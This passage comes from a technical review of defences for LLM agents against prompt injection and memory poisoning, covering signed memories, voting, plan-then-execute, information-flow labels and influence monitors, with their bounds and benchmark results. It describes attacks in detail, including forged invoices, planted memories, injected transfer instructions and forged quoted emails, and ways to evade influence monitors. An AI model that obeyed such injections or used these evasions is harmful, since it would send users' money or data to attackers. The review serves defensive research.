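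SMSR is a defence for such stores with a mathematical limit on how often planted memories succeed. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, combines three mechanisms.

1. **Signed writes.** A trusted server adds a cryptographic signature to every memory that arrives by the normal route. The agent ignores memories without a valid signature.
2. **Random removal.** For each question, the software retrieves the 20 most relevant signed memories. It then draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five alone. It repeats the draw and the answer five times.
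3. **A vote on verdicts.** Another model, the judge, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The software returns an answer with the most common label.

Signing stops an attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key. In Sharma's tests, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. It doesn't stop false memories that an ordinary user plants by talking to the agent, or that come from a web page the agent summarises, because the server signs those too. The other two mechanisms are for these cases.

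If one of the 20 memories is malicious, each draw of five has a $1 - \binom{19}{5}/\binom{20}{5} = 25\%$ chance of including it, by the earlier formula for subsets of documents. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every answer from such a draw is malicious. The chance that at least three of the five answers are malicious is then 10.4%, which is the certified limit. Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8% to 10.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the agent and the judge, and the rate was also 8.0% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced it as the agent.

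The limit rises quickly if the attacker plants more memories or the store is small.

| Memories retrieved | Malicious ones | Certified limit | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

To keep the limit at 10% or below, the software would have to retrieve 39 memories if there were two malicious ones and 57 if there were three. Sharma suggests rejecting near-duplicates and limiting how many memories each user can write. But memories accumulate, so an attacker who can plant only one a day may have three by the third day.

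The certificate also covers only one question at a time. If users ask the targeted question ten times and the software makes fresh draws each time, a 10.4% limit per answer means the chance of at least one malicious answer could be as high as about two in three.

Sharma also tried counting identical answers instead of verdicts. A false answer repeated word for word can then win even when most answers are harmless, because different wordings of "I don't know" are counted separately, like the differently worded addresses for the plumber's workshop. In one run of 15 scenarios, using the same sets of answers, the attacker succeeded 93.3% of the time when exact wording was counted and 13.3% when the judge's verdicts were counted. The 13.3% was partly luck, since the rate over 450 trials was 37.8%. Sharma didn't repeat the exact-wording vote at that scale.

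The proof counts an attack as successful only if at least three of the five verdicts are malicious, but the published procedure returns the most common verdict. Two malicious verdicts, two of "neither" and one correct verdict would produce a tie. The 10.4% limit therefore holds only if ties never go to the malicious answer. If ties always went to that answer, the limit would be about 37%.

The judge is a larger problem. In the experiments, Sharma specified the correct answer and the attacker's answer for every scenario, but a deployed system usually has neither. If a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers without them, the software could discard those answers, and a vote would add little. But if the judge makes mistakes, an attacker can try to write a false memory that leads to answers the judge will accept. Grouping the answers by the value they give, such as a spending limit of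 50,000 dollars, would avoid having to judge which is correct.

Random removal also discards legitimate memories. If only one of the 20 memories contains the right answer, each draw includes it just 25% of the time, so the right answer rarely gets a majority. In Sharma's tests, accuracy without an attack fell only from 90% to 85%, so most of those questions evidently didn't depend on drawing one particular memory.

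In a more realistic test, an attacker planted false claims only by talking to the agent, which saved and signed them itself. Attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time without SMSR and 5.3% with it, over 150 trials. All the tests concerned answers about a fictional company's policies, and none measured whether a planted memory could cause a tool call.

### No certified result on a standard agent benchmark

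No published result appears to certify how far retrieved text can change an agent's tool calls on AgentDojo or any other standard agent benchmark. Pandey and colleagues tested payments they had designed themselves. Ghitu and Wicker used a public collection of tool calls, but their attacker alters the training data.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) comes closer in one respect, because it uses BFCL, a standard benchmark of tool calling. The attacker adds tools with misleading names or descriptions, and another model generates new ones in response to the agent's choices. The certificate is a statistical upper limit on how often the agent still chooses acceptably under these attacks. For all four models tested, this upper limit was below the lower limit for their performance without an attack. The certificates therefore show that the models are vulnerable, but they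 don't limit what a different attacker could do.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo to test a defence against poisoned tool descriptions, which remain in the agent's context and can influence every step. It reports very low attack success rates, but these are measurements, not proven limits. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) provides computer-checked proofs about data leaks for 25 small example agents. Those agents follow a plan fixed before they read untrusted text, and the proofs do not cover agents whose model chooses every tool call.

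## Blocking or measuring influence instead of bounding it

Voting and added noise limit how much each document can influence the action. Some designs instead keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. These designs need no corruption budget, and the agent can still act on a fact that appears in only one document. Monitoring tools let the model read everything, but they estimate how strongly each passage influences the next action and intervene when the estimate is high.

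### Planning before reading

In the simplest blocking design, the model writes out its tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this "plan-then-execute". For the plumber's bill, the plan would be to search the inbox for the invoice and then call the payment tool. If an email tells the assistant to forward the user's files, the assistant doesn't forward them, because the plan contains no such call.

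The model still has to read the email to fill in the account and the amount, and a hidden instruction can change both. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The bill would go through five steps.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and calls the inbox search.
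2. Ordinary software stores the invoice email and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as EMAIL1.
3. The privileged model tells the quarantined model to extract the account and the amount from EMAIL1.
4. The software stores the answers as ACCOUNT1 and AMOUNT1, without showing them to the privileged model.
5. The privileged model calls the payment tool with these two names, and the software inserts the real values as it makes the call.

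The email can change the values in the payment but not which tools the agent calls. The sequence of tool names satisfies noninterference if no step depends on a hidden value.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes a whole program that calls the tools and the quarantined model. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source, and checks a policy before every tool call. A policy might allow payments only to accounts that come from the user's message or list of saved payees.

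Tracking sources through a program is easy to get wrong. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a gap in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later line can then send an email that depends on the flag, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns programs that its policy has stopped. Each stop can reveal one bit about a secret, so the reruns let an attacker collect the secret bit by bit.

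Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including code that a model writes during a run, and checked the proof by computer. The theorem does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes, and it assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly.

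### Labels on what the agent reads

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose its tool calls one at a time instead of fixing them all in advance. It labels every tool result as trusted or untrusted, and the context takes the label of the least trusted item in it. FIDES allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only when the context is trusted.

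On its own, this rule would block payments for the rest of the task once the assistant read one email. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted fields with names, as in the dual-model pattern, and leaves trusted fields visible. The model might see an email's date but not its text. It can pass the hidden text to a quarantined model or read it directly, which makes the context untrusted. A policy can also treat arguments differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a chat message but allowing untrusted text in the body.

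### AgentDojo results and the tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They also tested a basic agent, with and without the same policy checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
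| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 61 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, an early reasoning model. But an operator deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with an agent that has no checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 34 points fewer tasks than that agent, partly because the model made mistakes with hidden values. In the travel tasks, using o1 raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68%.

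Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either agent with checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded these after inspecting the attacks by hand. Their reasons for such exclusions included that an attack only changed some text, or that the policy allowed the action.

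The zero depends on labels that a real operator would not have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels already matched the attacks being tested. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted payment description but showed the amounts, which were labeled trusted. The model saw a large amount and changed the password. Anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so that label would be wrong for an incoming payment.

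Strict policies still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, even with more recent models. In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half as many as without them. Many of the tasks require a payment or an account change based on a file, which the policies forbid however capable the model is.

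Their own agent, Randori, runs on LLMbda with label checks always on, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It can do so because its plans may "endorse" an untrusted value, which means declaring it trusted. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers disabled endorsement, the label check blocked this attack, but the agent completed noticeably fewer tasks.

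Garby and colleagues also worked out how much of this resistance came from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Only the other 47 tested the label checks. Even a perfect score on those 47 is consistent with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

Planning first can also fail outright. For a task that required following a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. Although the program was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file chose which tool calls it made. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

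### A false value inside a permitted call

Blocking protects the choice of tool much better than it protects the arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the body. In FIDES, an instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the assistant will then send to the right person.

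For the plumber's bill, the quarantined model might read a forged invoice and return the attacker's account number. The assistant then pays the attacker if the policy accepts untrusted account numbers. Requiring a trusted number prevents this, but the assistant can't pay even a genuine bill using the number in the email. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and that CaMeL's developers had excluded it from their threat model.

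Voting can protect some of these values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include a pattern similar to RobustRAG among their designs. An assistant could commit to its search query and its call to the payment tool before reading anything, then take the account number from a vote over ten web pages. Noninterference would protect the choice of tool, and a certificate could protect the account number. The payment amount would remain unprotected, since only the invoice contains it.

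### Limiting a reply to a few bits

A privileged model's next step sometimes depends on information in untrusted text. As in the *L3M* design, the software can restrict the quarantined model's reply to one of a short list of $n$ options, so the reply carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or one bit for a yes or no.

Such a limit also bounds the probability of harm. Suppose the agent asks at most $m$ questions, each with $n$ possible replies, and untrusted text can reach the agent only through those replies. Imagine that the software ignores the text and picks every reply at random. Whatever sequence of replies the attacker would have caused, the random choices match it with a probability of at least $1/n^m$, and the agent then behaves just as it would have under attack. Therefore

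$$\Pr[\text{harm under attack}] \le n^m \cdot \Pr[\text{harm with random replies}].$$

The factor $n^m$ equals 2 raised to the total number of bits. With five yes-or-no questions, the factor is 32, so a harmful action with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance under random replies has at most a 1 in 31,250 chance under attack. With 20 questions, the factor is about a million and the bound is useless. As with DP-Fusion's bound, the operator can measure the starting probability without any clean documents. Here, the operator does so by running the agent with random replies.

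The bound is also useless if one reply leads directly to harm. If the question is whether to pay a forged invoice, the agent pays it half the time when replies are random, and doubling that probability gives 1, which is no limit. The options themselves can matter more than their number. A one-bit choice between the plumber's account and the attacker's can send money to the attacker, whereas a six-bit choice among 64 saved payees can only send it to someone the user has chosen to pay.

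FIDES labels each reply with its type, so a policy can accept a yes or no from untrusted text while rejecting free text. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the agent asks whether three emails contain a meeting request. If the reply is yes, a second query extracts the date, time and participants, and the agent passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them. The emails have only one bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but much more over what the event contains. The planner that Costa and colleagues ran on AgentDojo did not restrict replies this way, so its results don't measure the benefit of doing so.

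In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) use a similar restriction. Their agent starts a temporary branch to read untrusted text, and the branch can return only a value from a fixed set. They point out that a hijacked branch "can still select an allowed false value". On two sets of tasks, one of them their own, the system completed 64% to 91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were independent attack attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

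### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for agents that disclose private data as part of their job, such as an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Dongol's PlanTERS framework, from November 2026, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text.

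Let $V(s, x)$ be what the attacker sees when the user's private data is $s$ and the attacker's messages are $x$. In simplified form, an agent is relatively secure if, for all $s_1$, $s_2$ and $x$,

$$V_{\text{agent}}(s_1, x) \ne V_{\text{agent}}(s_2, x) \;\Rightarrow\; V_{\text{ref}}(s_1, x') \ne V_{\text{ref}}(s_2, x') \text{ for some } x'.$$

If an injection lets the attacker tell two versions of the user's data apart, some message to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart. An email that says "send your calendar" doesn't violate this condition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar, but an email that makes the agent add a password-reset code does, because no message could make the reference agent send that code.

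Dongol proves that a monitor can guarantee relative security for every plan by revoking tools. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call and doesn't restore any of them during the run. Injected calls can come only after that first read, so the monitor refuses them all. If the refusals have no visible effect, the attacker sees the messages that the reference agent would have sent, in the same order. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can also see when each message goes out, unless further conditions hold.

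The timing of the revocation matters. In one example, the agent reads an email, revokes its sending tool, and only then reads a secret. An injection in the email can still act before the revocation and send private data left in the agent's memory from an earlier session.

The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, independent of the secret and the monitor's refusals. If an injection can run several commands and permanently change the agent's stored values, it can copy a secret into a message the agent already planned to send. Revoking tools doesn't stop this, because the call that leaks the secret is part of the plan.

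PlanTERS covers leaks of information, not harmful actions that reveal nothing. A payment to the wrong account could lose the user 240 euros without violating relative security. Revoking the payment tool when the assistant opens the invoice would block both an injected payment and the real one. The comparison with the reference agent wouldn't show that the real payment was blocked, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and can't pay either.

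The framework excludes agents that choose each call as they go, as well as tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

Relative security doesn't use probabilities or limit how much data leaks. Dongol describes an agent that lets a stranger guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong". If an injection makes the agent send the whole secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, some guess could have told them apart. A stricter definition closes this gap by fixing the reference agent's input without regard to the secret. Agents that revoke tools as described also meet this definition.

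Dongol applied the test to small models of the dual-model pattern. Without labels, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into a reply that the plan sends to the attacker. With labels like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks that reply, but it also blocks the honest one. In another example, the plan sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers count as public, so they pass the check, but an injection can control the answer so that the number sent reveals one bit about the notes. Dongol did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to prevent this.

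### Removing a passage and checking the action

CausalArmor, a monitor that Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) present in *CausalArmor*, lets the model read untrusted text and propose an action. If the action is a sensitive one, such as sending or writing something, the software measures how much each part of the context contributed to it. For a part $X$ of the context $C$ and a proposed action $Y$, the contribution is

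$$\Delta_X = \ln P(Y \mid C) - \ln P(Y \mid C \text{ without } X).$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to paying account 9020. Without a planted page, the probability falls to 0.1%, so the page contributes $\ln(0.9/0.001) \approx 6.8$. Without the user's request, it falls to 30%, so the request contributes $\ln(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.1$. Because the page contributes more than the request, the software treats the page as suspicious. Another model rewrites the page to remove instructions, and the software deletes the agent's later reasoning in case the injection has affected it. The agent then chooses again.

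Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this test needs, so Kim and colleagues calculated them with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. On AgentDojo, averaged over the models and attacks they tested, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time, and the agent completed 75% of tasks when nobody attacked. When the software left the earlier reasoning in place, attacks succeeded 1.75% of the time.

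The CausalArmor paper also tests Gemini 3 Pro on shopping tasks from the DoomArena benchmark, in which a model writes the injections after reading the conversation so far. CausalArmor reduced attack success from 89% to 3.7%, while task completion in the absence of attacks fell only from 74% to 71%. The agent took 38% longer. A trained filter let 5.6% of attacks succeed but reduced task completion to 55%. On these measurements, CausalArmor reduces usefulness much less than FIDES or CaMeL with policies on, though the tests used different models and attacks.

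Kim and colleagues also prove a bound. For a task with $T$ steps and $N$ possible malicious actions,

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}] \le T \cdot N \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much more likely the model is to choose the right action than any malicious one when the untrusted text is removed. The margin $\gamma$ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than a malicious one. Every malicious action is therefore at least $e^{\beta+\gamma}$ times less likely than the right one, and adding up the probabilities of malicious actions over all steps gives the bound. With ten steps, five malicious actions and $\beta + \gamma = 10$, the bound is 0.23%.

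The proof assumes that $\gamma$ is positive after the cleaning step, which is what a defender would most want to prove. Kim and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on the attacks they tested but don't prove it for every text. They also count malicious tools, but whether a payment tool is malicious depends on the account it pays. If the attacker might want any of ten billion account numbers, $N$ is ten billion, and $\beta + \gamma$ must exceed 23 before the bound limits anything.

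An attacker can also hide influence by planting the same information on several pages. If two planted pages both give account 9020, removing either one leaves the other to support the payment, so the payment's probability might fall only from 90% to 85%. Each page then contributes 0.06, far less than the user's request, and neither looks suspicious. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could spread their influence over several passages. Voting avoids this problem because both pages count against the corruption budget.

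Cleaning works best when the attack is a command. A planted page that only states a false account number contains no instruction to remove, and Kim and colleagues designed the cleaning step to preserve factual information.

AttriGuard, another monitor from 2026, replays the agent with weakened versions of what it has read. As Dongol describes it, AttriGuard blocks a tool call that doesn't recur in the replay. This also tests one call against the text the agent has read and doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve with a different text.

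### What "locally sound" covers

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates a passage's influence without removing any text. It considers small random changes to the embeddings of the passage's tokens and estimates the mutual information between those changes and the model's next token, which is how much one could learn about the changes from the token. The mutual information is zero when the changes don't affect the token.

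Exact mutual information is too expensive to compute for a large model. GIF therefore approximates the model near the current text by a simpler system with Gaussian noise, which has the formula

$$\mathrm{GIF} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det(I + \tau M).$$

The matrix $M$ describes how far small changes in each direction move the model's next-token probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\tau$ sets the size of the changes. In one example, an applicant's CV contains an instruction for a hiring agent to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

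Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, with six open models. It flagged nearly all of the harmful flows. GIF combined with a small model that judged the flagged passages matched or beat GPT-5.5 at less than one eightieth of the cost. Estimates from small models also carried over to models up to 200 times larger. These figures measure detection, so they can't be compared directly with the attack success rates for CausalArmor or FIDES.

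The researchers prove, with a computer-checked proof, that GIF is "locally sound":

$$\text{true information flow} \le \mathrm{GIF} + o(\tau).$$

The term $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$ as the changes become smaller. The guarantee applies to one passage in one prompt, and only in the limit of very small changes. It also assumes that the model responds smoothly near the current text. For a change of any fixed size, the error could be large. Replacing a word moves its embedding by a discrete step that can't be made arbitrarily small, and an attacker can replace every word on a page. Štorek and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't cover arbitrary changes to the prompt.

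A low score can even accompany complete control. Suppose the model is choosing between two account numbers and gives the attacker's a probability of $p$. If a small change to the page shifts the model's relative preference by a typical amount $s$, the formula reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + s^2 p(1-p)\right).$$

With $s = 1$, the score is 0.16 bits when $p$ is one half, but only 0.00007 bits when $p$ is 99.99%. A page that makes the model almost certain of the attacker's account can therefore score far lower than one that leaves it undecided, because small changes no longer alter the answer. The high detection rates suggest that the injections in the benchmarks rarely made the model this certain, but those attacks may not have been designed to do so.

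A score is a certificate only if someone proves that every text below the alarm threshold is harmless. Neither CausalArmor nor GIF comes with such a proof, so an attacker can look for a text that changes the action without raising the score. Vote counting doesn't require secrecy, but Kim and colleagues advise operators to keep the scoring model secret or change it regularly, because an attacker with a copy can test injections against it in private.

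## What a limit on influence costs in usefulness

A proven limit on influence generally restricts honest documents as well as corrupt ones. The more a task needs a document to change what the agent does, the more the limit reduces the agent's usefulness. For differential privacy, the definition sets the minimum ε that allows the change a task needs.

### The smallest ε that leaves a document useful

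Suppose the plumber emails to move his visit to Thursday. Without the email, the assistant has a probability $p$ of 1% of changing the user's calendar to Thursday. With it, the user wants that probability, $q$, to be at least 90%. Putting the genuine email in place of a blank one changes one document, so differential privacy requires $q \le e^{\epsilon} p$, which means

$$\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

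Here the minimum is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. The same limit applies to an attacker's email, so it can multiply the probability of any action by up to 90. For example, a clean probability of 1 in 10,000 could rise to 0.9%.

The inequality also applies to the chance that the assistant does anything other than the right action, which has to fall from $1-p$ to $1-q$. This gives a second minimum, $\epsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, which is often larger than the first when the user needs the right action almost every time. The table uses the larger of the two.

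| Right action without the document | With the document | Smallest ε | Ceiling for a 1 in 10,000 harmful action | Ceiling for a one-in-a-billion harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 4.5 | 0.9% | 1 in 11 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6.2 | 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% | 99.9% | 6.9 | 9.9% | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 22.9 | No limit | No limit |

The limits in the first three rows can be acceptable if the harmful action is very unlikely beforehand. An assistant that is updating a calendar has almost no reason to wipe the user's files, and if the chance of that is one in a billion, multiplying it by 90 still leaves it at less than one in ten million.

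The last row applies to copied details, such as account numbers. Before the assistant reads the bill, the plumber's account number and the attacker's are each one of perhaps ten billion it could write. An ε large enough to let the plumber's number reach a probability of 90% also lets the attacker's reach 90%. In general, the ceiling for a harmful action is at least its clean probability times $q/p$. If the genuine and forged actions are equally unlikely beforehand, no ε can allow the genuine action while blocking the forged one.

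A short list of options reduces how much influence the bill needs. If the assistant can pay only the user's 64 saved payees, the bill has to raise the probability of choosing the right one from 1 in 64 to 90%, which requires an ε of at least 4.1. A forged bill could still make the assistant pay the wrong saved payee, but it couldn't send the money to anyone outside the list.

The Rényi bound in DP-Fusion (Thareja et al.) is less favourable. Raising the probability of the calendar change from 1% to 90% requires a total order-2 divergence of at least 4.4. At that divergence, the bound allows the probability of a 1 in 10,000 action to rise to 9% instead of 0.9%.

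### Facts that many documents repeat

A mechanism can limit each document's influence more tightly when several genuine documents support the same action. If $m$ of them together raise the action's probability from $p$ to $q$, the group bound requires only $\epsilon \ge \ln(q/p)/m$. At that minimum, an attacker with $k'$ documents can multiply a probability by at most $(q/p)^{k'/m}$. For $q/p = 90$, one planted page can multiply a probability by at most 1.6 when there are ten genuine pages, compared with 90 when there is only one, although a real mechanism may need a larger $\epsilon$ than the minimum.

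A limit on influence reduces usefulness least on tasks like finding the plumber's account number on ten web pages. Llama-2 scored one point lower on multiple-choice questions when Xiang and colleagues had it vote. GPT-4o-mini scored at most one point lower with ReliabilityRAG, even on biographies.

The loss grows when honest sources disagree. A search on whether a twenty-year-old boiler is worth repairing, for example, may return several reasonable opinions. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one consistent majority and would favour the view of the highest-ranked pages on such questions. They suggest that a future version could look for several large groups of agreeing pages, then summarise each view or ask the user what they meant.

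Repetition is also less common than search results make it look, as Pandey and colleagues' counts of independent sources showed.

### Answers that combine documents

Suppose the user asks whether the plumber's bill matches his quote, and the two figures are in separate emails. A vote over emails read one at a time fails because neither email answers the question alone. Differential privacy doesn't reduce the influence each email needs. If both emails together raise the probability of a right answer from $p$ to $q$, and removing either returns it to $p$, the limit must allow each email the full $\ln(q/p)$. That amount can't be divided between them as it can among ten agreeing pages.

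RobustRAG lost between 14 and 21 points on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, even without any attack. Splitting the question into simpler ones would work for the plumber's bill, since the assistant can extract the amount from each email and a program can compare them, but each amount would then come from a single source.

### Facts found in one document

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentLure, a benchmark of tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. In one, the user says only "pay my latest electricity bill", so the agent has to get the amount and the account from the bill. The attacker adds a note telling the agent to also send the same amount to another account as a service charge. A filter that permits only the tools the request calls for doesn't stop this, because the extra transfer uses the same payment tool.

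AgentLure has 40 tasks, each combined with eight kinds of attack. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with some of the defences that Weng and colleagues compared.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 28.8% | 1.00× |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool result | 75.0% | 18.8% | 14.11× |
| Allow only tools that fit the request | 65.0% | 8.8% | 0.81× |
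| Fix an abstract plan first (ACE) | 80.0% | 11.6% | 1.26× |
| Check calls against a plan and a list of arguments (DRIFT) | 80.0% | 8.1% | 2.88× |
| Rerun with the request masked and compare calls (MELON) | 65.0% | 1.6% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 87.5% | 3.8% | 1.24× |

ARGUS, the team's own defence, doesn't limit how much a document can influence an action. It checks whether the influence comes from a legitimate part of the document:

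1. The software derives a few rules from the user's request, and keeps a graph of which documents and actions led to which others.
2. When the agent reads a document, a language model divides it into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous.
3. Before any call that changes something, a model traces every argument back to the passages that support it.
4. If an argument rests on an anomalous passage, another check asks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value.
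5. A last check compares the whole action with the rules from the first step. The software then releases the call, or blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

Most of the protection comes from labelling passages. When Weng and colleagues treated every document as one benign passage, attack success rose to 25.0%. They also had the people who wrote the attacks rewrite them with full knowledge of the defence, which raised success only from 3.8% to 5.9%. But each rewritten attack had only one scored attempt, and a persistent attacker would get more. The five-point loss in completed tasks is two tasks out of 40.

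Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They wrote 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision the task already requires. In one, a buyer disputes a damaged item, and the user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer argues for $1,074.99, for example by stating that the displayed figure excludes a $175 repair allowance.

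On average across five models, ARGUS reduced attack success from 17.0% to 9.8%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 95.3% to 78.9%. ARGUS relies on a language model to recognise benign evidence, and a claim about a repair allowance resembles ordinary evidence. A filter that deletes suspected injections had a similar weakness. It completed 98.0% of tasks, but 12.1% of attacks that misstated a fact succeeded, compared with 2.4% of those that stated a new goal.

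CaMeL held attack success to 1.3% but completed only 13.3% of the tasks. The low completion rate may be partly due to its policies, which Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves and which required recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields.

In all 90 cases, the user's request identifies a source that settles the disputed decision, which makes them favourable in that respect. Zhang and colleagues propose accepting each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the buyer would have no influence on the amount, and the user would lose nothing. The rule doesn't help with a forged bill from a plumber, because the plumber is the authority on what he charges.

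### Instructions the user wants followed

Limiting influence reduces usefulness most when the document determines the action. Weng and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to do what Alice asked in her email. An agent that treats the email purely as data has nothing to do. Voting across documents doesn't help, since there is only one email, and the agent can't plan which tool to use before it knows what Alice wants.

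AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, contains legitimate instructions from third parties as well as injected ones. Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma on it. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, reduced attack success from 53.4% to 1.0%, but it also reduced task completion from 61.7% to 45.6%. Their own method reduced attack success to 1.6% and still completed 60.0% of tasks, partly because its training examples include tool results the agent should act on. A defence can therefore stop most fixed attacks and complete nearly as many tasks as before. Neither method offers a proof, though, and no training can teach a model to distinguish a genuine email from a forgery with the same words.

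### The argument that agents may always fall for injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build a general argument on this last difficulty in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on the approval if it is real and refuse if the sender invented it.

The argument uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. In their analysis, an injection supplies a false value for one of the factors, such as a forged sender or an invented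 approval. A subtler attacker tries to sway the agent's judgment without falsifying any of them, for instance by warning that the user may lose an important client unless the agent confirms a meeting.

The theorem concerns two situations that look identical to the agent after all its checks. The same action is right in one and serves an attacker in the other. The agent must therefore take the action with the same probability, $x$, in both. It carries out the attack with probability $x$ and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability $1-x$. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or higher.

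The theorem doesn't prove that such pairs exist in every deployment, so the "always" in the title overstates it. For example, an agent with a trusted record of approvals could tell the two refund emails apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that such pairs will become common as agents gain autonomy, because an attacker can invent any context while each check covers only some claims.

In one experiment, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission only to read and summarise emails. A second model rewrote each attack email, up to 15 times in each of three attempts, until the assistant sent an unauthorised reply. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. Ordinary software could compare the quotation with the user's sent mail, so the 96.7% figure applies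 to assistants without such a check.

Filters and training didn't solve the problem either. Two injection classifiers did at best slightly better than chance at separating 4,200 emails that claimed false authority from near-identical harmless ones. Llama 3.3 70B, told only to summarise, replied to 54.0% of the emails with false claims, and a version trained with SecAlign replied to 88.2%. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, the same family of training had the opposite effect on Gemma, making it do too little.

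### Does it help to bound only rare, costly actions?

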